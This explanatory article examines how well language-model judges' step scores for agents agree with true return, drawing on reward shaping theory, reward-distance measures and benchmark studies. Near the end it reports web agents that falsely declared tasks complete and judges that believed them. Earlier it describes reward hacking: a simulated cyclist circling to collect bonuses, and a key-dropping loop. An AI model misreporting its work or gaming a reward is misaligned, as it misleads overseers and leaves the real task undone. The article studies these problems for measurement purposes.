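# Checking a language model's credit assignment against true return

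## Returns, credit and scores from a language model

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for an outcome among the actions that came before it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, asking how to divide the credit for a successful run among the many decisions inside it. It is important for current agents, many of which are language models that browse the web, write code or operate a computer over dozens of steps, often with their work judged only at the end. One remedy is to have a language model read the record of the run and score each step. Experiments are needed to check whether these scores agree with the reward that each step actually leads to.

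### Episodes, policies and value

An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and moves to the next state. The policy gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s.

When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself, and there are two common ways to divide its output into actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each new token (a word or a piece of one) as an action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action fully determines the next state, which is the same text with the new token added. For agents that use tools, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) treats the model's whole reply at one turn as the action. The next state then depends on a website or a terminal,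 and the agent may see only part of that state. A judge that scores an agent's steps is usually scoring turns.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

If the task gives a single reward R at its last step, the return from k steps earlier is γᵏR. This equals R at every step when γ = 1, but when γ is below 1, the same success yields a smaller return the longer it takes. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models sets γ to 1, and note that a smaller value would mildly favour short outputs. The true return includes only the task's own rewards, not bonuses added to speed up learning.

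Any one return is partly luck, so the useful quantities are averages. With E for the average over everything that can happen when a stated policy acts:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | the state at step t is s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | the state at step t is s and the action is a]

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value of a state. Q is the value of taking a particular action in that state and then following the policy. The advantage is Q minus V, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Many training algorithms use the advantage directly, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. All of these quantities depend on the policy as well as the state. For example, a good opening move in chess has little value if the player who continues the game will blunder.

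Credit is closely related to value, but researchers have not settled on a single formula for it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect several candidates, including Q and the advantage, and illustrate the difficulty with a small task in which the first action alone decides the outcome. After a good first action, every later action has a high Q because success is already certain, even though none of them contributes to it. Their advantage is zero, which matches the ordinary sense of credit better than their Q does.

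### Why a reward at the end leaves credit open

Suppose an agent works for fifty steps and fails. It receives a single reward for the whole episode, though the fatal mistake may have been at step 3 or step 48, or the failure may have been only bad luck. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, does not distinguish between these cases. It runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average outcome from each run's outcome, and uses the result as the advantage of every step in that run. As Chenchen Zhang observes, one wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

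Over enough runs, good actions appear more often in successes, so this crude scheme can work, particularly when episodes are short. Agent episodes are often long. Zhang's survey gives 5 to 20 turns for the simulated household and shopping tasks ALFWorld and WebShop, 20 to more than 100 for the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench, and 50 to 100 for OSWorld, where the agent operates a desktop computer.

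The problem is worse at the start of training, when the agent rarely succeeds. If all the runs of a task fail, their outcomes are equal, so comparing them gives no information about which actions help. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a small language model on groups of eight runs per task. In the first iteration, all eight runs failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of 16 on WebShop.

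The classical solution is to learn a value function, but delayed rewards make that hard too. According to *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on redistributing delayed rewards, if the learner relies on complete returns, the number of states that a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially with the length of the delay, and the returns vary widely. Methods that instead update each state's estimate from the next state's estimate avoid some of that variance but introduce bias.

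There is usually no answer key for an agent's steps either. A line in a mathematical solution can often be checked and marked right or wrong, but *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent's actions have no such clear-cut correctness. A web agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back" and lose almost nothing. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like a retreat but is necessary. That detour is good because of what it leads to, which is what return measures.

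### What a language model can supply

A language model has learned a lot about how tasks usually go, such as that a key opens a locked door, so it can rate a step before any reward arrives. These ratings come in several forms.

The oldest method is to give the agent extra reward for each subgoal it reaches. The language model sets the subgoals by breaking the task into parts. *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) tests one such method, CALM, on a key-and-door game. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate phones, with milestones that a model generates and adapts.

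A judge's score per step is more direct. One prompt, in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), asks for a label of positive, neutral or negative, where "positive" covers steps that clearly move towards completion and steps that gather information needed later. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, have a model sort each step of a computer-use episode into one of nine classes, each with a score from a human rubric. (By default their training reward uses only the average of those scores over the episode, so every step still receives the same credit.)

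A simpler option is to ask the judge a yes/no question. Fan and colleagues ask whether each step made progress towards completing the task, and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

Hindsight methods ask how likely the action becomes once the outcome is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, put the successful ending into the prompt and compute the probability of the action again. Their credit is the discounted return multiplied by a ratio,

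ρ = h(a | s, final outcome) / π(a | s),

where h is the probability of the action given the outcome. An action that success makes more probable has a ratio above 1 and gains credit. In practice they estimate h from the language model's token probabilities and replace the denominator with the average of those estimates over the episode, so the working number is an approximation of the ratio in the formula.

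A process reward model is trained to score intermediate steps. Xi and colleagues train theirs to predict Q, which they call "promise". A second term in the training objective fits the change in Q from one step to the next, which they call "progress".

Finally, the language model can write the reward as a program. In *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes code that turns each state and action into a few task-relevant factors. A small network then converts these factors into per-step rewards whose sum is as close as possible to the reward for the whole episode. In Eureka, described in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model revises its reward code using summaries from training.

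These numbers are of different kinds. A subgoal bonus is a reward, and a hindsight ratio is a multiplier. The question "Did this step make progress?" doesn't specify who will act next or how well, although Q depends on both. Only the process reward model is meant to estimate Q directly, and its accuracy is limited by the data behind it. Chenchen Zhang classes judges, critics and process reward models as proxies until somebody calibrates them against real continuations or interventions.

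### A task with two decisions

A small task shows the gap between a score and a return. The agent starts in state A, where it can take a key, which leads to state B, or search the room, which leads to state C. In B and C it can try to open a door or wait. In B, "open" succeeds with probability 0.8 and "wait" with probability 0.2 (perhaps someone opens the door from the other side). In C, both succeed with probability 0.1. Success gives a reward of 1 at the second step, failure gives 0, and the episode then ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

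Two policies matter. The behaviour policy, which produced the recorded episodes, picks each action with probability 0.5. The target policy, whose return somebody wants to know, picks "key" and "open" with probability 0.9 wherever they are available. (Estimating the target policy's return from the behaviour policy's episodes goes by the name of off-policy evaluation.)

The true values for the target policy follow by working backwards. In B and C the reward, if it comes, comes at once, so there is no discount:

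V(B) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

V(C) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

From A the reward is one step further off, so the values of B and C shrink by γ:

Q(A, key) = 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666

Q(A, search) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

V(A) = 0.9 × 0.666 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.6084

(The 0.9 in the two lines for Q is the discount factor. In the lines for V it is the policy's probability.)

Suppose a language model reads a description of the task and scores each action, and these scores are meant to estimate Q for the target policy.

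| State | Action | Judge score | True Q | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | key | 0.9 | 0.666 | 0.0576 |
| A | search | 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.5184 |
| B | open | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| B | wait | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.54 |
| C | open | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | wait | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The advantage of taking the key is tiny because the target policy takes it nearly every time, so the policy's average choice is almost as good. Under the behaviour policy, the key and door are unchanged, but the agent is less likely to use the key well. The value of B therefore falls to 0.5, the value of A to 0.27, and Q for the key to 0.45, which puts the advantage of taking it at 0.18.

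The hindsight ratio can also be computed exactly here. *GraphHCA* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to reduce it to the probability of success from the next state divided by the probability of success from the current one. Under the behaviour policy, the probability of success is 0.5 from B and 0.3 from A, so the ratio for "key" is about 1.67, the same as Q divided by V (0.45 over 0.27). Exact hindsight credit therefore reflects value, and the uncertainty is in the language model's estimate of it.

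The judge's scores are all too high, though each looks plausible on its own because taking a key and opening a door with it are sensible actions. No policy could achieve the 0.9 given for taking the key, since even an agent that always opened the door afterwards would get only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In A and B the better action has the higher score, but in C "open" scores twice as much as "wait" although the two are equally hopeless.

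All of this is easy to see next to the true columns, which exist because the task came with its success probabilities written down. A real agent's task doesn't come with them. An agent on a live website may pass through a given state only once, and that visit produces a success or a failure, not a probability such as 0.74. A failure after "open" in B doesn't refute the judge's 0.95, since that score allows for some failures, and a success doesn't confirm it. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) starts from the same lack of step-level truth and uses reruns of restored episodes instead, but warns that a finite number of reruns is itself a measurement with errors. The problem is how someone who has only the judge's column could find out that the scores are wrong.

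## What it means for a score to agree with return

Whether the judge in the key-and-door task is wrong depends partly on how someone uses its scores. Someone choosing between two actions only needs the better one to score higher, even if both scores are too high, while someone forecasting how often the agent will succeed needs accurate scores. "Agreement with return" can mean at least five claims, each with its own test.

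### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Judge's result for the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| The levels are right | Average the returns that follow all steps with a given score, and compare that average with the score | Fails: every score is too high, by 0.15 to 0.5 |
| Actions in one state are in the right order | Compare the scores of two actions from the same state with their Q | Passes in A and B; in C it prefers one of two equal actions |
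| Steps across an episode are in the right order | Rank the episode's steps by score, then by Q or advantage | Fails for "search" followed by "wait" |
| The sign of the advantage is right | Subtract the judge's average score for the state, weighted by the policy, and compare signs | Right in A and B; in C it finds a difference where there is none |
| Whole policies are in the right order | Compare each policy's average total score with its average return | Fails for some pairs |

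In the episode where the agent searches the room and then waits, the search is the harmful step. Its advantage is −0.5184, while the wait's is 0 because nothing the agent does in C affects the return. The judge ranks them the other way, scoring the search 0.4 and the wait 0.3. Their Q values are nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.1, and differ only because of the discount. A ranking of steps therefore needs a stated target. For example, "wait" in B has the third-highest Q of the six actions but the lowest advantage.

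The failure on whole policies is less obvious, because the judge gets the easy comparisons right. Suppose one policy always takes the key and then waits, for an expected return of 0.18. Another takes the key half the time, opens the door whenever it has the key, and waits otherwise, for an expected return of 0.405. The discounted judge scores average 1.35 per episode for the first policy and 1.21 for the second, so someone choosing between them by judge score would pick the first, which succeeds less than half as often.

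Scores can have the right levels without putting actions in the right order. Under the behaviour policy, a judge that gave both actions in A a score of 0.27 would pass the levels test there, since 0.27 is the average return from A, but its scores would not distinguish the key from the search. Scores can also correlate highly with return and still have the wrong levels. Across the six rows of the table in the previous section, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with Q (1 would be a perfect straight line), even though every score is too high. Their correlation with the advantage is only 0.53. A report that a judge "correlates with true value" therefore doesn't establish whether its scores have the right levels, or whether they track Q or the advantage.

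Haiyue Zhang similarly separates five targets for real agents: rank order, calibrated size, step correctness, value for recovering from a failure, and usefulness in training. The difference between size and order also matters in measurement. When Zhang measured the same steps twice by rerunning episodes, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.74 for values but only 0.33 for ranks.

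### Reading a score as a reward, a value or an advantage

The right test also depends on what the score is supposed to represent. If it is a reward, the discounted sum of an episode's scores should track the episode's return. If it is Q, each score should match the average return from that step onwards, and adding the scores together makes no sense.

The judge's scores for taking the key and opening the door add up to 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.755, about twice the largest return possible in any episode of the task. Part of the excess comes from the judge's generosity, but the true values of Q for the same two steps add up to 0.666 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.386, which is also impossible as a return. Each Q already includes the chance of later success, so the sum counts the same success twice, and even a perfect estimator of Q would fail a test designed for rewards.

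Advantages do add up, if the sum begins with the value of the starting state:

V(A) + Adv(A, key) + γ Adv(B, open) = 0.6084 + 0.0576 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.72

This is exactly the expected return of taking the key and then opening the door, 0.9 × 0.8.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a test called episode return correlation, which applies to scores read as rewards. It takes a set of episodes, computes each episode's discounted total under the scores and under the true reward, and correlates the two totals. The test needs only logged episodes with known outcomes, which makes it attractive for agents. However, it doesn't show which step inside an episode earned the credit. GRPO gives every step in an episode the same advantage, so its totals could correlate well with true return even though its scores carry no information about individual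 steps.

### The same step under another policy

Q and the advantage both depend on which policy chooses the later actions, so anyone using either one must also specify that policy. The step "take the key" has an advantage of 0.18 under the behaviour policy and 0.0576 under the target policy, but its text is the same in both cases. A judge that sees only the text has to give the same score for both, so the score must be wrong for at least one of them.

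The advantage of taking the key shrinks under the target policy because that policy already takes the key nine times in ten. It shrinks even though the target policy makes better use of the key, which widens the gap in Q between taking the key and searching from 0.36 to 0.576. In this example, only the ranking of the two actions holds whichever policy the agent follows. Even an agent that always waited in B would get 0.18 from taking the key and 0.09 from searching.

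Researchers who measure step values make this choice whenever they pick a model to continue from the step. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, set out two common definitions for steps in mathematical solutions. The Monte Carlo label is the fraction of T sampled continuations that reach the correct answer:

r(i) = (number of correct continuations after step i) / T

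This is an estimate of the value under whichever model writes the continuations, with γ = 1. The other definition, from work on process advantage verifiers, adds a term for progress under a second model μ:

r(i) + α [r_μ(i) − r_μ(i−1)]

α sets the weight of the second term. The label combines a value under one policy with a change in value under another, so a judge could match either model's values perfectly and still disagree with the label. Lee and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model for the first term and a different 1.5-billion-parameter model for the second. Process reward models trained on the two kinds of label scored 38.8 and 49.6 on PRMBench, a benchmark for models that score reasoning steps. The labels differ in form as well as in which model continues the solution, so the gap doesn't isolate the policy's effect, but it does show that the choice of target affects the trained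 model's score.

The choice of comparison actions also matters. Zhang's reference subtracts the unweighted average success rate of four sampled alternatives from the success rate of the action taken, whereas an advantage would weight the alternatives by how often the policy chooses them. If "search" were the only alternative to "key" in the running example, Zhang's method would give 0.576 under the target policy, ten times the advantage.

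### The discount and the horizon

The discount factor γ has a similar effect. For the target policy, Q for taking the key is 0.74γ, which is 0.74 with no discount, 0.666 at γ = 0.9 and 0.37 at γ = 0.5. Changing γ never changes which action is better in this task, because every success comes at the same step, but it can in longer tasks. Suppose a careful route succeeds with probability 0.8 after ten further steps, and a quick route succeeds with probability 0.4 after one. Without a discount, the careful route is worth twice as much. At γ = 0.9, the quick route is better, because it is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the careful route is worth 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.28.

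A step limit can matter even more. If the software running the agent stopped every episode after a single step, taking the key would be worth nothing.

Judges are seldom told the agent's policy, the horizon or the discount. In the example prompt that Pignatelli and colleagues print for CALM, the language model receives a key to the symbols on the game map, a statement that the agent's task is to win the game, and one transition to assess. The prompt includes none of these three details. The human annotator who supplied the reference answers read the same prompts, so agreement between the model and the annotator can't show whether the model's answers would change if the details were stated.

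A direct test would keep the transcript fixed and change only a sentence about what follows. For taking the key, the correct score falls from 0.666 to 0.45 when the description of the agent changes from the target policy to the behaviour policy. It rises to 0.74 under the target policy with no discount, and falls to 0 if the episode is about to end. A judge that gives 0.9 under every description isn't estimating Q, although its ranking of actions might still be useful. A judge's scores could also move in the right direction by the wrong amount, so the test would have to compare the changes with measured values.

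### Added rewards that leave the best policy alone

Many methods add a language model's scores to the task's reward. This changes the return that the agent is trained to maximise, and it might be expected to change the best policy as well. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that never does. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add

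F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward at every step. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every other term in the middle. This leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect. Every policy's expected return from a given start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

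The potential can be absurd. Suppose a judge sets Φ to 10 in state C, where the agent has no key, and to 0 everywhere else. Searching then adds an immediate bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Leaving C at the next step subtracts 10, which is also 9 after the discount, so Q for searching is still 0.09. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) state the general result: for any policy, shaping lowers both Q and V in a state by Φ of that state. The advantage therefore doesn't change.

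The choice of potential still affects how quickly the agent learns. If Φ equals the value of each state under the best policy, that policy's value becomes zero everywhere in the shaped task, and much of the learning is already done. A language model that estimates the values of states reasonably well could therefore help as a potential, and its mistakes would slow learning without changing the goal. (The same number has to serve for entering a state and for leaving it. If the judge scores the state afresh each time and gives different answers, the terms no longer cancel.)

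A plain bonus for each subgoal has no such guarantee. Consider a version of the task that never ends, in which the agent can pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again. A bonus of 0.5 for every pick-up, collected at every second step, is worth

0.5 (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

The reward at the door is at most 1, so the agent does better by picking up and dropping the key forever. With a potential of 0.5 for holding the key and 0 otherwise, picking it up adds 0.45 to the return and the drop that follows subtracts 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the cycle adds nothing.

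This has happened in practice. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that CALM's subgoal bonuses may change the best policy. Their game has no action for dropping the key, which rules out this particular loop. But even a single bonus can do harm. In the running example, one of more than 0.63 for searching the room would make searching the best first move. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward that isn't a difference of potentials may lead to a worse policy unless more is known about the task. Subgoals can still be useful, since the potential can depend on how many the agent has completed. Klassen's slides show this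 for a grid in which the agent must collect numbered flags in order.

When a text agent's state is the whole transcript, no state recurs, so we can always construct a Φ, step by step, that reproduces whatever bonuses a judge has given. But this Φ may not meet the requirement that it be zero at the end of the episode. One practical check is to add up the discounted bonuses in each of many episodes of the same task. If every possible episode had the same total, the bonuses couldn't change the best policy. That is no longer guaranteed when the totals differ, and it then matters whether the more successful episodes get the larger totals.

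The telescoping sum also shows a weakness in episode return correlation. The shift of −Φ(s₀) is the same for all episodes that start in the same state, but it varies between starting states, so two equivalent rewards may not correlate perfectly. Gleave and colleagues tested an agent that moves along a line from varying starting points and found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1. For a language model agent, every new task is a new starting state, so it is safer to compute the correlation separately for each task.

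### When a wrong order does no harm

Training can tolerate another kind of disagreement, this time in the scores that take the place of the advantage. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(a|s), which makes action a more likely, multiplied by the score of a. Suppose a judge adds an amount b(s) to the score of every action in state s. The average effect on the update is

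Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ 1 = 0

Adding the same amount, called a baseline, to every score in a state has no effect on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

In the running example, a judge might add 1 to both scores in C because of how the agent describes the room. With true values for everything else, "open" and "wait" in C would both score 1.1, higher than any other action in the task, so a ranking of steps would put two worthless actions at the top. But the extra point would not change the average update to the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable preference per action. Under the target policy, the agent opens with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. The extra point raises the preference for opening by 0.1 whenever the agent opens and lowers it by 0.9 whenever the agent waits, so the average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1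 × 0.9 = 0.

A judge could rank the steps of an episode badly and still train an agent in the right direction on average. Zhang makes this point about baselines that depend on the history so far. Individual updates become noisier, however, which matters when training uses only a few runs per task. The baseline also can't depend on the action or on anything the action influences. This rules out using the average score of the whole episode, since later steps partly result from the current one. Bad rankings are still a problem when the scores are used for diagnosis instead of training, because someone looking for the step where a run went wrong could pick the wrong one.

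### Distances that ignore shaping

Two rewards can differ at every step and still favour the same policies, so comparing their numbers directly can be badly misleading. Several researchers have designed distances between reward functions that first remove differences that don't affect which policies are favoured. These distances seem well suited to comparing a judge's rewards with the task's own.

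The earliest is EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), from Gleave and colleagues. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state, with a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently of each other. A potential added to s lowers the reward of every transition out of s by the same amount, so the formula can use the average reward for leaving s to cancel the potential. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when either reward is rescaled or shaped.

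A small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K grows when the chosen transitions neglect those that the best policies would visit. The guarantee can be weak. With γ = 0.9, K = 1 (its smallest possible value) and ‖R‖ = 1, a distance of only 0.01 allows a loss of 1.6, more than the whole key-and-door task can pay.

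A measurement can also miss serious errors if its data rarely covers the situations where they occur. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a small maze. It matched the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. On transitions from a randomly moving agent, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a learned reward. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, while those trained on the learned reward averaged −5.47, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. Adding an expert's transitions to the random ones raised Mirage's measured distance to 0.397. A judge that is seriously wrong in one rare kind of case could pass in the same way.

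Another difficulty with EPIC is that it draws S and S′ independently, so it needs rewards for transitions that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward wasn't trained on anything like this, so its value there is close to arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), draws next states from a model of the environment. This keeps the comparison close to transitions that can occur, but somebody must supply the model.

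Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) go further in *STARC* and construct distances that are zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. A reward of 1 for a successful opening in B and a flat reward of 0.8 for every attempt have the same average, so they favour the same policies. The STARC distance between them is therefore zero, while EPIC can treat them as different. This matters for judges, which often score an action without access to its outcome.

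One STARC distance replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value under some fixed policy. This is simply the advantage. The procedure computes the advantages implied by each reward, scales both sets to the same overall size and measures how far apart they are. For the running example, with the behaviour policy as the fixed one, the true advantages are ±0.18 in A, ±0.3 in B and 0 in C. If the judge's scores serve as rewards, they imply ±0.374, ±0.225 and ±0.15. The distance is 0.57, on a scale where 0 means the same order of policies and 2 the exact reverse.

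Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks with 32 states and 4 actions. The STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the return actually lost, against 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. When they estimated distances from samples in a simulated robot-arm task, two rewards whose true distance was 0 came out about 0.9 apart. The estimates still put four alternative rewards in the expected order, so they could rank judges even where their values were unreliable.

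All three distances suit small tasks much better than transcripts. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them where a dataset contains true rewards. They also need wide coverage of possible transitions, and Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that this is hard to get even on a ten-by-ten grid. The grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring squares will experience fewer than 400. Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance adds further averaging terms to handle the missing transitions, and they tested it on games, robot tasks and hospital records.

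When states are text, almost all pairs of states are impossible transitions, because if a state is the transcript so far, the next state has to begin with that same transcript. EPIC would pair the start of one agent's shopping trip with the end of another's software repair, and the judge would have to score the step between them. The number of judgements is also a problem, since standardising 1,000 transitions against 1,000 sampled state-action pairs takes up to two million. DARD would avoid most of the impossible transitions, but its model of the environment would have to predict what a live website or a terminal does next.

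EPIC is simpler to apply when both rewards depend only on the state reached. This is the case in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which computes EPIC for a reward based on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. The correction terms reduce to a constant, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the CLIP reward and the true reward. In effect, it measures how well CLIP separates goal states from other states. The same test would work for a judge that only had to recognise finished tasks, but not for one that scores the steps along the way.

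STARC avoids impossible transitions by sampling real ones, but it needs the value function V under both rewards. Under the task's own reward, computing V means estimating how often the agent would succeed from each of many half-finished transcripts. Anyone with those estimates could compare the judge's scores with them directly.

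## Human labels as a substitute for return

The easiest way to check a judge is to show the same steps to a person and count how often the two agree. Many published tests of judges use this method because it doesn't require rerunning a task or estimating a value. But a person who labels a step usually isn't estimating the return that will follow, so a judge can match the person's labels exactly and still be wrong about the return.

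### A key, a door and one annotator

Pignatelli and colleagues ran an early test of this kind for CALM, their method of giving an agent a bonus for each subgoal. They used KeyRoom, a small MiniHack game that shows two rooms as a grid of text symbols. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. They collected 256 transitions from random play, each showing the map before and after one action, and balanced the set so that key pick-ups, unlocked doors and uneventful steps appeared about equally often.

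Pignatelli and colleagues prompted open-weight models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, to identify whether the agent had achieved a subgoal in each transition. Some prompts listed the two subgoals (pick up the key, unlock the door), while others let the model choose its own. They treated a human annotator's answers as correct. They did not measure return or train an agent, and they list the lack of training as a limitation.

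The best F1 score in their main results was 0.83, from Llama 3 70B. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that get a "yes"). The annotator found a subgoal in 171 transitions and none in the other 85. A program that always answered "subgoal achieved" would therefore have 171 hits, 85 false alarms and no misses:

F1 = 2 × 171 / (2 × 171 + 85 + 0) = 342 / 427 ≈ 0.80

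The best model's F1 was thus only 0.03 higher than that of a program that ignores its input. The model's lead in accuracy was larger, at 75% against 67%. In a further experiment that also showed the action, its F1 rose to 0.86.

The 0.80 figure applies only if a model didn't have to name the right subgoal to score a hit. The paper's definition of a hit requires only that the model and annotator both identify that a subgoal is achieved, so reporting an unlocked door when the agent had picked up the key would count. However, the result tables list 0.33 for random guessing, which fits a choice between key, door and neither, whereas a coin flip between yes and no would have an F1 of about 0.57. It is unclear from the paper which rule was used for the counts.

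F1 also doesn't show how the models got their scores. When given the full game screen and the two subgoals, Llama 3 70B had an F1 of 0.66 and raised 3 false alarms on the 85 uneventful transitions. When it chose its own subgoals, its F1 rose to 0.82 and its false alarms rose to 66. Its own subgoals could be very easy to achieve. In one response, it listed "avoid obstacles" and marked it as achieved because the agent had moved without hitting a wall.

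False alarms would matter much more in training, where uneventful steps are far more common than in a balanced test. At its best F1 score, the model correctly flagged 93% of real subgoals and wrongly flagged 61% of the other transitions. If one step in a hundred achieved a subgoal, those rates would produce about 65 false bonuses for every correct one.

The answers also depended heavily on presentation. With the subgoals supplied, gemma-1.1-2b scored 0.00 on the full screen, where it never answered "yes", and 0.76 on a cropped view of the same transitions. Removing the spaces between map symbols changes how a model splits the map into tokens, but not the return that follows a key pick-up. This change raised gemma-1.1-2b's full-screen score to 0.53 and cut Llama 3 70B's from 0.66 to 0.16.

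Even perfect agreement with the human labels would have been little evidence that the model judges the value of steps correctly, because the labels count a step as positive only if it achieves one of the two subgoals. A step that brings the agent next to the key counts as a negative, although the agent can't get the key without steps like it.

### Whole episodes

Human labels come closest to return when they cover a whole episode. If a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a correct success label is the episode's undiscounted return. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges could identify success. They collected 1,302 episodes of four language models working on web tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks included shopping, posting on forums and using office software. Six experts recorded whether the agent in each episode succeeded,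 caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. A second expert relabelled one agent's episodes on the WebArena benchmark and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases.

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the episodes each one passed were failures. The benchmarks' automatic rules had a higher precision of 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the real successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. An official reward can therefore be a poor measure of success too, and a judge that disagrees with it may be right.

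These errors carry over to comparisons between agents. On WebArena, the three methods gave these success rates, in per cent:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Automatic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rules both ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. Someone using the judge or the rules to choose between the two agents would have picked the worse one.

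Many of the judge's mistakes came from believing the agent's claims. One agent was supposed to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened a product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then declared success, and the judge repeated the claim. In other cases the judge overlooked part of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent only found the product and reported its name, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

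The judges in this test were models from 2024 and early 2025, so the precision figures are out of date. How the errors arise still matters for scoring single steps, because a judge that reads the agent's reasoning along with its actions can credit a step that did nothing if the agent described it confidently.

### Every step of an episode

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop-computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each depending on the ones before it. For each step in agents' episodes, which averaged 55 steps, annotators recorded which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible in the environment, whether the step makes progress on it, and whether the step completes it. They produced 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 person-hours.

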